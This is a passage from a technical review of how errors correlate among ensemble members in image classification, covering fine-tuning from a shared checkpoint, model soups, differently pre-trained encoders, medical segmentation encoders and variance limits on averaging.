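If the encoder is frozen, every member receives the same features, and resampling can change only the readout. The usual readout is a logistic regression. For two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, training looks for the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

where zᵢ is the list of features for image i. The first term is large when the readout gives confident wrong answers, and the second discourages very large weights. This function is convex, which means that it has the shape of a bowl, and with λ above zero it has a single lowest point.

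Changing the seed changes where a readout's training starts, but the loss has a single minimum, and training to completion reaches it from any start. Ten readouts trained this way from different seeds are therefore the same classifier, and the correlation φ between the errors of any two is 1.

Resampling the training data moves the minimum of the training loss, but the movement shrinks as the training set grows. Jain and Bates prove that, for a smooth model whose form matches the data, the entropy measure of disagreement among bootstrap fits falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. With ten times as many training images, the readouts would disagree about a tenth as much by this measure. Real readouts do not match the data exactly, so this rate is only a guide.

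Bagged readouts assign different labels mostly to images whose score w·z + b is close to zero. If a malignant lesion's score is far on the benign side, a small shift in w and b will not change its label, and every member will classify it as benign. Confident errors are therefore the most likely to be shared, and neither voting nor averaging can correct an error that every member makes.

In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a readout, in effect a logistic regression at each position in the image, from four different seeds on each frozen encoder. For five encoders of similar design, the scores of readouts that differed only in seed had an average correlation between 0.960 and 0.993, depending on the task. Resampling the training images, which they did not do, would probably have lowered these correlations somewhat.

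Small training sets leave more room for variation. One of Jain and Bates's tasks was to label skin lesions benign or malignant from 900 training images. They passed each image through a frozen ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and trained a two-layer readout on the resulting 2,048 features. Training a two-layer readout isn't a convex problem, so re-seeding also made a difference. The variation from resampling was 0.55 times the variation from re-seeding, the highest ratio among their four tasks. There were more than twice as many features as images, so the data did not determine the readout very precisely.

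A developer who bags readouts on a small medical data set may therefore see the members disagree fairly often, but combining them cannot recover any information that the encoder has discarded.

Lee and colleagues trained ensembles whose members shared their first layers and then branched. In one four-member ImageNet ensemble, sharing the first two layers raised accuracy from 64.1% to 65.7%, because each branch became more accurate than a separate network. In another design, an ensemble that shared all five convolutional layers, which extract most of the features, reached only 55.3%, below the 56.8% of a single network. Because accuracy can rise when members share more layers, a rise in accuracy is not evidence that their errors have become more different.

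### Fine-tuning and the loss basin

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so the members can use different features. They all still start from the same checkpoint, except for the new final layer, which starts from random weights and is a small part of the network. The remaining variation comes from the order of the training images and random alterations to them, such as crops and flips.

Researchers picture the possible settings of a network's weights as points on a landscape, where the height of each point is the loss, a measure of how badly the network performs. A basin is a region of low loss. Training moves the network downhill, and two runs that start from the same checkpoint usually end in the same basin.

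To test whether two networks are in the same basin, a researcher mixes their weights. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks, the mixture is

w(α) = (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂,

where α runs from 0 to 1. At each step the researcher builds a network with the mixed weights and measures its loss. If the loss along the way rises well above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends, there is a barrier and the networks are in different basins. If it does not, they are in the same one.

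Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang reported in 2020 that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually share a basin, meaning that loss doesn't rise significantly along the straight line between their weights. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, confirmed this for image classifiers fine-tuned from ImageNet checkpoints, measuring accuracy instead of loss and finding no significant drop along the line. Loss generally does rise between networks trained from different random starts.

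The test compares the networks' weights and doesn't measure whether they make the same errors. Reordering the neurons inside a network, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged but moves the network to a different point in weight space, possibly across a barrier from the original. Two networks in different basins may therefore make exactly the same errors. To learn whether a shared basin matters for an ensemble, researchers have to compare the members' predictions.

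### One checkpoint compared with five

Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared two kinds of ensemble, each made of five ResNet-50 networks. In the first, all five members came from a single ImageNet checkpoint. In the second, each member came from its own checkpoint, pre-trained with the same design and images but from a different random start. They fine-tuned every member on the target task and averaged the predictions. They repeated the comparison with self-supervised checkpoints, which are pre-trained on images without labels.

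| Target task | Pre-training | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | With labels | 97.52% | 97.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | With labels | 85.65% | 86.82% |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | With labels | 62.23% | 64.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-supervised | 97.97% | 98.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-supervised | 87.33% | 88.10% |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | Self-supervised | 65.77% | 67.04% |

Ensembles built from five checkpoints did better than those built from one in every row of the table. On CIFAR-100 with labelled pre-training, a single fine-tuned network scored 84.47%. The ensemble from one checkpoint improved on that by 1.2 points, and the ensemble from five improved on it by 2.4. Members of the two ensembles had the same average accuracy, so the additional gain came from greater differences among the members of the five-checkpoint ensemble.

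The study also lets us estimate how many errors the members shared. Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured how often two members predicted different labels and divided this by the error rate. On CIFAR-100, the result was 60% for the ensemble built from one checkpoint and 83% for the ensemble built from five. Since each network was wrong on 15.5% of the images, two members disagreed on about 9.4% of all images with one checkpoint and 12.8% with five.

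Error inconsistency cannot exceed these percentages, so members must share the rest of their errors. Two members with the same checkpoint must both have been wrong on at least 11% of the images, and two with different checkpoints on at least 9%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 2.4%. The error correlation φ was at least about 0.64 with one checkpoint and 0.51 with five. Separate pre-training probably reduced the overlap, but even members with different checkpoints shared more than half of their errors.

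Varying the fine-tuning procedure helped a little. Sadrtdinov and colleagues gave each member different training settings and random alterations to the images. On SUN-397, with self-supervised pre-training, this raised the one-checkpoint ensemble's accuracy from 65.77% to 66.51%. The five-checkpoint ensemble also improved, from 67.04% to 67.49%, so a gap of about one point remained.

In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) had found a similar advantage on 19 image tasks with only 1,000 labelled images each. They considered it impractical to divide so little data further, and a bootstrap sample would have contained only about 632 distinct images. They used networks of several sizes and two pre-training datasets; the results below are for ResNet-50s pre-trained on one of these, Google's JFT-300M.

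A single fine-tuned network averaged 70.6% across the tasks. An ensemble of networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with different seeds averaged 74.9%, and one drawn from 15 checkpoints pre-trained with different seeds averaged 76.5%. Part of this 1.6-point difference may be due to fine-tuning, because Mustafa and colleagues tried four training schedules for each of the 15 checkpoints but kept the settings fixed for the single checkpoint. When they varied the settings for the single checkpoint too, its ensemble averaged 75.6%, 0.9 points below the 15-checkpoint ensemble.

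The advantage also depended on the kind of image. On everyday photographs, the ensemble from 15 checkpoints scored 81.3%, against 78.5% for re-seeding. On the group of tasks that includes medical and satellite images, it scored 86.2%, against 85.9%. Different pre-training seeds may therefore matter less for medical classifiers than the overall average suggests. Mustafa and colleagues compared accuracies but did not report how often the members misclassified the same images.

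More recently, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned their optic-cup networks, leaving all the encoder weights free to change. Among pairs built on the same checkpoint or release, the average correlation between scores was 0.867 with frozen encoders and 0.871 or 0.864 after fine-tuning, depending on the learning rate. About a fifth of these pairs combined two sizes of one encoder, so the average could hide a fall in correlation among pairs that differed only in seed. Still, the average gives no sign that fine-tuning makes such members fail independently.

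### Leaving the basin

Since networks from one checkpoint usually share a basin, a developer might try to push some of them out of it. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried this with snapshot ensembles, in which one network trains in cycles. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which moves the weights away from their current position. The rate then falls so that the network can settle, and the developer saves a copy as the next member.

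Longer cycles with higher learning rates moved the networks out of the basin. On CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pre-training, the members then disagreed about as much, relative to their error rates, as members from separate checkpoints (81% against 80%). But the average member's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 82.5%. The ensemble scored 85.6%, slightly below a single normally fine-tuned network and well below the 87.3% of an ordinary one-checkpoint ensemble.

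With each cycle, accuracy on the training images rose or stayed at its maximum while accuracy on new images fell. Sadrtdinov and colleagues concluded that the networks were overfitting, that is, learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. They were losing what they had gained from pre-training. More disagreement helps little if it comes from additional errors on images the other members classify correctly.

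Moderate settings worked better. Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed StarSSE, a variant in which the developer fine-tunes one network normally and then trains every other member separately from that network, so the members spread out without drifting further away at each cycle. The best settings kept them inside the basin, and with labelled pre-training the ensemble scored 86.30% on CIFAR-100 and 64.20% on SUN-397. This closed about half of the gap to five checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and about four-fifths on SUN-397. On CIFAR-10, StarSSE did slightly worse than ordinary re-seeding.

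The method also outperformed re-seeding when Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. They did not compare it with an ensemble built from several CLIP checkpoints because of the cost of pre-training them. Developers often can't build such an ensemble either, because companies that release large pre-trained models usually publish only one copy (Nam and Lee, *Ex Uno Pluria*, 2024).

Nam and Lee made ensembles from one trained network without further training. They stored the weights at low precision and rounded each one up or down at random, so that every copy was slightly different. For an ImageNet network with 307 million weights, averaging ten such copies reduced the error rate only slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%.

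### Averaging the weights

Networks in the same basin can also be merged. Weight averaging takes M fine-tuned networks of the same design and computes the mean of each weight:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M)/M.

The result is one network, often called a model soup. Averaging predictions requires running all M networks on every image, while a soup takes no more computing time than a single network.

A soup, which averages the weights of several networks, works only if the averaged weights also have low loss. If a region of high loss separates the networks, the soup may predict poorly even when every original network is accurate. For this reason, developers usually make soups from networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and often use images held back from training to choose which networks to include.

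Averaging the weights of networks that share a basin does not always improve accuracy. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues averaged ordinary re-seeded networks on CIFAR-100, the soup was no better than the individual networks. Soups of StarSSE networks did improve, and with self-supervised pre-training they matched the accuracy of an ensemble of the same networks. Networks that had left the basin made poor soups. The networks have to differ enough for averaging to help, but not so much that a barrier separates them.

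A soup gives only one prediction for each image, so there is no vote, no disagreement to warn a user, and no error correlation to calculate. A developer could keep the original networks and run them alongside the soup, but would lose the saving in computing time. A platform might have five filters, any of which can block an image. If it merges them into a soup, a harmful image has to get past only one network instead of five.

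## Ensembles built from different pre-trained models

A developer can build an ensemble from networks that differ in design, training method or pre-training images. The errors of these networks usually overlap less than those of networks built from one checkpoint, but in most measurements they still coincide much more often than independent errors would.

### What can differ between members

Two pre-trained networks can differ in at least five respects, listed here from the smallest change to the largest.

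| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Two ResNet-50s trained identically from different random weights |
| Hyperparameters | Two ResNet-50s trained with different learning rates |
| Architecture | A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet's labels |
| Training objective | A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels and one trained on the same photographs without labels |
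| Pre-training data | A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a CLIP network trained on captioned images from the web |

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, whereas a ResNet applies small filters across the whole image. The training objective is what the network learns to do. The SimCLR method, for example, trains a network without labels to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph.

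Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) used this order to compare 82 networks in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. The steps overlap somewhat, because a new architecture usually needs its own hyperparameters, and a network with different pre-training data often has a different objective.

### Eighty-two networks on ImageNet

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired a standard ResNet-50 with each of 82 other networks. Of these, 51 differed from the ResNet-50 in hyperparameters, 17 in architecture, two in training objective and 12 in pre-training data. For most comparisons, the researchers used only networks with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet.

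This restriction matters because they measured overlap by error inconsistency, the share of images on which exactly one network is right. If two networks have error rates p and q and are both wrong on a share j of the images, their error inconsistency is p + q − 2j. Replacing one network with a less accurate one can therefore raise error inconsistency without reducing joint failures. But when both error rates stay near 24%, each extra percentage point of error inconsistency means half a point fewer joint failures.

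Error inconsistency rose in the order listed in the table, from re-seeded copies to networks with different pre-training data. The networks that differed most from the ResNet-50 tended to have both a different objective and different data, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The result for training objective alone is based on only two networks.

The partner most different from the ResNet-50 was ALIGN, a network that learned to match images with text from the web. ALIGN classified the ImageNet photographs by comparing them with the names of the categories, without training on ImageNet's labels. The ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of the images and ALIGN on 75.5%. Their ensemble was right on 83.4%, 6.9 points more than the ResNet-50 alone.

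That gain shows that the two networks made many different errors, but not that their errors were independent. A combined prediction is rarely right when both networks are wrong, so both were probably wrong on at most about 16.6% of the images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 5.8%. The accuracies are compatible with any error correlation φ up to about 0.59.

### Specialisation by type of image

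When only one of two networks is right, the combined prediction usually follows the more confident one. Suppose the first network gives a probability of 0.9 to "fox", which is correct, while the second gives 0.5 to "dog" and 0.3 to "fox". The average is 0.6 for "fox" and at most 0.3 for "dog", so the ensemble correctly predicts "fox". If the second network had been very confident in "dog" and the first unsure, the ensemble would have predicted "dog".

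Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that when only one network in a pair was right, the pair's combined answer was more often correct if the two had been trained differently. In a re-seeded pair, the two networks showed little difference in confidence on these images. When they paired the ResNet-50 with a small version of CLIP, each network tended to be more confident on the images that it alone classified correctly. This pair therefore classified a larger share of the split cases correctly, and it also had more of them.

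CLIP did better on categories of human-made things, and the ResNet-50 did better on categories from nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this specialisation reflects how the two sets of training images were collected. A network that differed from the ResNet-50 only in architecture also specialised to some degree, but not in any particular group of categories.

A gain measured across all of ImageNet may therefore not carry over to a narrower task. For instance, an ensemble for identifying plants might benefit less from a model that is strongest at classifying furniture and vehicles.

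To test whether the networks had learned different features, the researchers combined features from two networks, ranked them by how little they overlapped, and trained a readout on the top-ranked features. To reach 76% accuracy, pairs that differed only in seed needed an average of 2,304 features, pairs with different architectures needed 1,392, and pairs with different pre-training data needed 512. A second network can therefore supply information that the first one discarded.

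Different training can make even a much weaker network useful in an ensemble. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 with 76.2% raised accuracy to 77.7%. In another test, the researchers started from a network with 82.9% accuracy and added only networks with at most 77.4%, choosing each addition to maximise accuracy. The best ensemble reached 86.7%. These examples do not show that developers should generally prefer differently trained members to stronger ones.

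### Training data and architecture

Most of the networks with different architectures in that comparison were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. In a 2021 study of 52 networks, Geirhos and colleagues found that shared training images can outweigh large differences in design. On a set of sketches, networks trained with labels, networks trained without them and vision transformers all made errors that were highly consistent with one another. Some networks trained on far more data, including CLIP, were the clearest exceptions, and their errors were more like people's.

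The researchers suspected that networks trained on similar images learn the same shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but isn't reliably connected to the object, such as a background that often appears behind it. If this explains the shared errors, changing the training images should reduce them more than changing the architecture does.

They tested it with error consistency, κ, on five sets of altered images. They compared two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which has an older and quite different design. They also compared two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the photographs' textures with those of paintings.

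| Partner of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Sketches | Stylised images | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, trained on ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

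Across the five sets, κ averaged 0.66 for the two designs trained on the same photographs and 0.31 for the one design trained on different versions of those photographs. On silhouettes, which have no texture, changing the training images made almost no difference.

The last two rows test a related prediction. A vision transformer is flexible enough to learn the same shortcuts as a ResNet-50, but BagNet-9 processes only very small patches of an image, so it cannot use an object's overall shape. As expected, the transformer's errors resembled the ResNet-50's more closely than BagNet-9's did. So architecture does matter if it prevents a network from using features that other networks rely on.

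These figures probably exaggerate the differences somewhat, because κ also falls when two networks have different accuracies. A network trained on stylised images is probably better at classifying them, and BagNet-9 is probably worse at several of these tasks. The comparison supports the view that training data matters, but the images were deliberately unusual, so it does not measure the size of the effect on ordinary photographs.

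### Networks limited to shape or texture

Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, extended the idea behind BagNet-9 by training networks that could use only certain features. Some networks received images reduced to their edges, which keep an object's shape but remove most of its texture. The researchers detected edges with Canny, which gives plain outlines, and with Sobel, which gives softer edges and keeps some texture. Other networks could use only small patches, which show texture but not overall shape. None of the networks were pre-trained.

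In the main experiments, each network trained on 100 labelled images per category. On CIFAR-10, two standard networks with different seeds had an error correlation φ of 0.60. φ was only 0.14 between a patch network and a Canny edge network, and 0.17 between a patch network and a Sobel edge network. The two kinds of edge network had a φ of 0.32, probably because both relied on shape.

These correlations are among the lowest reported for image classifiers trained on the same images, but the restrictions also made some networks less accurate. The joint failure rate depends on both effects. For two networks with error rates p and q and error correlation φ, it equals pq + φ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]. The joint failure rates below are calculated from the published correlations and accuracies.

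| Data and pair | Accuracy of each | φ | Joint failure rate | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images: two standard networks | 52.5%, 51.8% | 0.60 | 37.8% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images: Sobel edges and patches | 51.9%, 42.2% | 0.17 | 32.0% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet: two standard networks | 60.3%, 60.3% | 0.65 | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet: Sobel edges and patches | 51.9%, 52.6% | 0.45 | 34.1% | 59.4% |

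With little training data, the edge and patch networks failed together less often than two standard networks. On ImageNet, which Jain and colleagues reduced to 96 by 96 pixels, the edge and patch networks again had a lower φ than the standard pair but failed together more often. The restrictions had lowered each network's accuracy by about 8 points. Someone choosing by φ alone would pick the edge and patch networks, the worse pair both for accuracy and for a system that fails only when both members fail.

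### Eleven encoders on medical images

In an October 2026 study, Choi and colleagues compared public encoders of the kind that medical developers adapt. The study covers segmentation (outlining structures in an image) rather than classification, but it is more recent than the ImageNet comparisons and measures shared failure directly.

The researchers chose 11 public encoders from eight families, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, several ImageNet networks, and BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical images and text. For each of five tasks, they froze each encoder and trained a simple readout from four different seeds. They scored each predicted outline by its Dice score, which is twice the area it shares with the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The researchers excluded a network from any task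 on which its average score was below 0.30.

They then correlated the scores of every pair of networks across the same test images. One group contained pairs that shared a checkpoint and pairs that combined the two sizes of DINOv2, which came from the same release. The researchers also added six encoders, bringing the total to 17. They used these to compare different checkpoints of one family, such as three versions of CLIP, with checkpoints from different families.

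| Task | 11 encoders: shared checkpoint or release | 11 encoders: all other pairs | 17 encoders: same family, different checkpoint | 17 encoders: different families | 11 encoders: effective size of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.56 |
| Left ventricle of the heart | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| Brain tumours | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.83 |
| Optic cup | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.42 |
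| Optic disc | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 2.92 |

Pairs sharing a checkpoint or release had correlations between 0.87 and 0.96, compared with 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs. Pairs of different checkpoints from one family fell in between, but were much closer to pairs of unrelated encoders than to pairs of identical ones. Choosing another version of CLIP therefore provides most of the available reduction in correlation, and choosing another family reduces it somewhat further.

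The task affected the correlation at least as much as the encoder family did. Two encoders from different families had a correlation of 0.65 on polyps but only 0.19 on the optic disc, the area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. So a correlation measured on one medical task is a poor predictor of the correlation on another, even for the same encoders.

Within each image, networks also often made mistakes in the same places, even when they had different encoders. Choi and colleagues marked every pixel that a network mislabelled and calculated the Dice overlap between two networks' marked areas. On the four tasks where they did this for the full test set, the overlap averaged 0.84 to 0.86 for pairs sharing a checkpoint or release and 0.40 to 0.50 for other pairs.

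### Effective size of the encoder ensembles

Correlated scores do not necessarily mean correlated failures. When roughly the lowest third of scores were again counted as failures, the correlation between failures (φ) averaged 0.70 to 0.89 for pairs sharing a checkpoint or release and 0.12 to 0.53 for other pairs.

We can also estimate joint failure rates from the published ratios and differences. On polyps, two networks with different encoders both failed on about 21% of images, compared with 27% for two networks sharing a checkpoint or release. On the optic disc, the figures were about 12% and 25%. If two independent networks each failed on a third of the images, both would fail on 11%.

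The last column of the table gives the effective size of ensembles with four different encoders, averaged over the possible combinations. It ranged from 1.56 to 2.92 across the five tasks. On three of them, four different encoders reduced variance no more than two uncorrelated ones would have.

The errors on the optic-disc task look nearly independent, but this may be partly because one network performed much better than the other. BiomedCLIP's average score was 0.93, well above the failure threshold of 0.86, while ResNet-18's was 0.73, well below it. BiomedCLIP almost never failed and ResNet-18 failed often, which limits how high φ can be. Unequal failure rates don't fully explain the result, though, because the scores themselves also had a low correlation.

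A developer would normally select good encoders instead of averaging over every combination. Choi and colleagues simulated this by using part of the data to find the best encoder in each family, then testing the four best of those on the rest. They repeated this with 200 random splits of the data for each of seven tasks. The effective size was below 2 in every split for polyps, the left ventricle, brain tumours and skin lesions, and in about half the splits for the optic cup, but rarely for the optic disc. Combining the best encoders from four families therefore did not reliably provide the equivalent of even two encoders with uncorrelated failures.

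Medical pre-training did not remove the overlap either. The researchers added four encoders trained on medical images, including RETFound, which learned from retinal photographs. The average correlation between different encoders fell from 0.68 to 0.65 on polyps and from 0.23 to 0.20 on the optic disc, but rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the optic cup.

### What fine-tuning changed

All of these measurements used frozen encoders. Choi and colleagues tested fine-tuning on two tasks with two learning rates and found that it can make different encoders fail more alike, even though each starts from its own checkpoint.

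| Task | Training | Shared checkpoint or release | Other pairs | Effective size of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic cup | Frozen | 0.87 | 0.31 | 2.42 |
| Optic cup | Fine-tuned, higher rate | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| Optic cup | Fine-tuned, lower rate | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.75 |
| Polyps | Frozen | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.56 |
| Polyps | Fine-tuned, higher rate | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| Polyps | Fine-tuned, lower rate | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.55 |

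On the optic cup, the correlation between different encoders roughly doubled, and an ensemble of four lost about a third of its effective size. On polyps, the correlation fell slightly and the effective size did not clearly change. Two tasks are too few to say which result is more typical.

On both tasks, fine-tuning narrowed the difference in similarity between pairs of encoders that shared a checkpoint and pairs of unrelated encoders. On polyps, this happened because the pairs sharing a checkpoint became less alike. On the optic cup, the similarity of those pairs didn't change, but the unrelated pairs became more alike. A developer who looked only at the difference could mistake the optic-cup result for an improvement in diversity.

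This effect also occurred when Choi and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and replaced the simple readout with a larger one that could use features from several layers. The correlation between different encoders rose from 0.31 to 0.64 on the optic cup, from 0.23 to 0.56 on the optic disc and from 0.64 to 0.82 on the left ventricle, but only from 0.68 to 0.69 on polyps.

A plausible explanation is that a simple readout leaves each encoder with its own weaknesses. For example, some encoders supply only a coarse 7 by 7 grid of features, which makes small structures hard to outline. Better adaptation may remove these separate weaknesses and leave mainly failures on images that are hard for every network. The smaller effective size does not imply more failures overall, because the researchers reset the failure threshold for each training method so that about a third of the scores fell below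 it.

This result limits what a developer can conclude from the ImageNet comparisons. The differences that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found between CLIP and a ResNet-50 might shrink if both models were fine-tuned on the same few hundred medical images, a case their experiments did not test.

### Families of vision-language models

Family membership made a similar difference among the 17 vision-language models in *Hidden Clones*. On its main benchmark, the error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.46 for questions about text in images, and 0.73 and 0.58 for questions that require several steps of reasoning.

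*Hidden Clones* puts the effective dimension of the 17 models at 2.86 on the main benchmark, and at 3.59 and 2.49 on the other two. Effective dimension here is the participation ratio, M²/Σρᵢⱼ², where M is the number of models and the sum covers every entry in the correlation table, including each model's correlation of 1 with itself. Squaring makes moderate correlations count for less, so the result is higher than the effective ensemble size used for the medical encoders, which would be only about 1.75 with the average correlations above.

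Most of the 17 models added little to the ensemble's accuracy. An ensemble of the best model from each of the eight families scored 86.63% on the main benchmark, compared with 86.70% for all 17. If those eight models had the average cross-family correlation of 0.53, their effective size would be about 1.70, almost the same as the full set's.

Large families could also harm the vote. Five of the 17 models came from one family, so their shared errors carried considerable weight. On 2.5% of the questions, the best single model was right but the accuracy-weighted vote was wrong. Voting within each family first and then between families corrected about a quarter of these cases, but it introduced errors on easier questions, and overall accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.57%.

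The models in a family typically share training data, architecture and training method, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.53 does not show which of these matters.

### Recent evidence on image classification

Neither of these 2026 studies measured how often separately pre-trained networks mislabel the same images. Other recent work covers only parts of that question. In each *LE-GDA* experiment, all the classifiers used features from the same CLIP network. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that the errors of small convolutional networks were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of image classifier, such as random forests, but none of these models were pre-trained. For models built on a shared pre-trained network, their measure of correlation compares average error on different test sets, so it cannot show whether two models fail on the same image.

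The 2021 comparison on ImageNet is therefore the closest evidence discussed here, but it is five years old and does not include current encoders or ensemble members fine-tuned on a common target task. An equivalent study today would need to measure φ or joint failure rates for pairs of fine-tuned classifiers, on test sets with enough errors to give useful intervals. Without one, a developer has little basis for assuming a particular error correlation between, for example, fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 classifiers.

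### Why different networks share errors

Networks from different developers or families may have been pre-trained on the same images. In the medical study, at least five of the 11 encoders were pre-trained on ImageNet, although they belong to four different families. Ensemble members usually share training images for the target task too. For the optic cup task, every network was trained on the same 649 photographs.

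Wrong labels in a test set can make classifiers appear to share errors. Geirhos and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. If a photograph of a fox is labelled "dog", two networks that both answer "fox" are both marked wrong. Suppose 6% of the test labels are wrong, both networks are marked wrong on all of those images, and their other errors are independent. If each network has a measured error rate of 24%, φ is about 0.20. If each has a measured error rate of 10%, φ is about 0.57. Wrong labels can exaggerate the correlation more for accurate classifiers because they account for a larger share of the recorded errors.

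Correcting the test labels would remove this effect, but not the influence of wrong training labels. If experts consistently mistake one kind of lesion for another, networks that learn from their labels may all reproduce the mistake. In that case the shared errors are real, and a test set labelled by the same experts would hide them.

Choi and colleagues could check part of this because six experts had outlined every optic cup in the test set. The main reference was a consensus outline, which counted a pixel as part of the cup if at least four of the six agreed. When the researchers scored the same predictions against each expert separately, the correlation between different encoders ranged from 0.33 to 0.37, slightly higher than the 0.31 against the consensus. The choice of test labels therefore did not create the correlation. But the networks had all trained on consensus outlines, so the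 check could not rule out an effect of shared training labels.

An experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how a shortcut can cause shared failures. They tinted the labelled training images of each of ten categories a different colour but left the test images untinted. After training three networks on the tinted images, they trained them further on untinted images, using labels that the networks had predicted themselves. A standard network and a patch network, both of which could use colour, then classified only 17.6% and 13.5% of the test images correctly, so they must have been wrong together on at least 68.9% of the images. An edge network, which could not use colour, classified 57.3% correctly.

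The researchers added the tint themselves, so the experiment isolates the cause. Shortcuts in real data are harder to identify. For instance, if malignant lesions in a data set have a ruler beside them more often than benign ones, any network that can detect a ruler may learn to rely on it, whatever its architecture or pre-training.

Finally, some images may be hard for any network. Choi and colleagues adjust for difficulty, but their adjustment does not establish whether the failures of unrelated encoders are correlated because of difficult images, shared target data or both.

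The study designs differ in which of these causes they can separate.

| Study | What the comparison changes | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | The partner of a fixed ResNet-50, at similar accuracy | Objective from pre-training data, in the most different pairs |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Texture of the training images, with architecture fixed | Shared errors from differences in accuracy, which also affect κ |
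| Jain and colleagues | Features available to each network, with images and labels fixed | Effects of pre-training, because none of the networks had any |
| Choi and colleagues | Encoder, with target images and labels fixed | Architecture from pre-training data and method |
| *Hidden Clones* | Model family | Architecture, training data and training method from one another |

Choi and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of architecture in two more tests. In the first, they compared five vision transformers of about the same size but with different pre-training. Depending on the task, the average correlation between them was 0.24 to 0.78, only 0.01 to 0.14 higher than for all pairs with different encoders. Sharing a general design therefore explained little of the similarity between copies of one encoder. In the second, they trained ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt networks from random weights.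 Pairs with the same architecture had correlations 0.13 higher than mixed pairs on the left ventricle and 0.32 higher on the optic cup, so architecture can matter even without pre-training.

Separating the causes properly would require a crossed experiment. Researchers could pre-train two architectures on each of two collections with no images in common, then fine-tune copies of each network on separate halves of the target data. Comparing pairs that share only one of these factors would show how much each contributes. New labels from experts who had not labelled the training data would show how many of the remaining shared errors came from the original labels. Pre-training large encoders for this experiment would take a lot of compute, but smaller networks would be enough to test whether the causes can be distinguished.

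## Averaging, weighting and stacking the predictions

A developer with several trained networks has to combine their predictions into one answer. Whichever rule the developer uses, the overlap between the networks' errors limits the gain. For averaging, a short calculation gives the limit.

### The variance of an average

Suppose M networks each estimate the probability that a lesion is malignant. A network's error on an image is its estimate minus the correct value, which is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one. Assume that every network's error has the same variance σ² across the images, and that the errors of any two networks have the same correlation ρ. The correlation ρ reflects the size of each error, whereas φ depends only on whether the predicted labels are right.

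The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. M networks have M variances, each equal to σ², and M(M − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by M and therefore divides its variance by M²:

Var = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²]/M² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

As M grows, (1 − ρ)/M shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so adding networks cannot bring the variance below ρσ². The effective ensemble size comes from the same formula. The table gives the variance of the average when σ² = 1.

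| Correlation ρ | 2 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second network removes 10% of the variance, and all further networks together can remove only another 10%.

The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from image to image. If every network's estimates are 0.1 too low on average, the ensemble's are too. Lower variance also doesn't guarantee more correct labels, because a label changes only when the averaged probability crosses the threshold between two categories.

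### Predictive diversity

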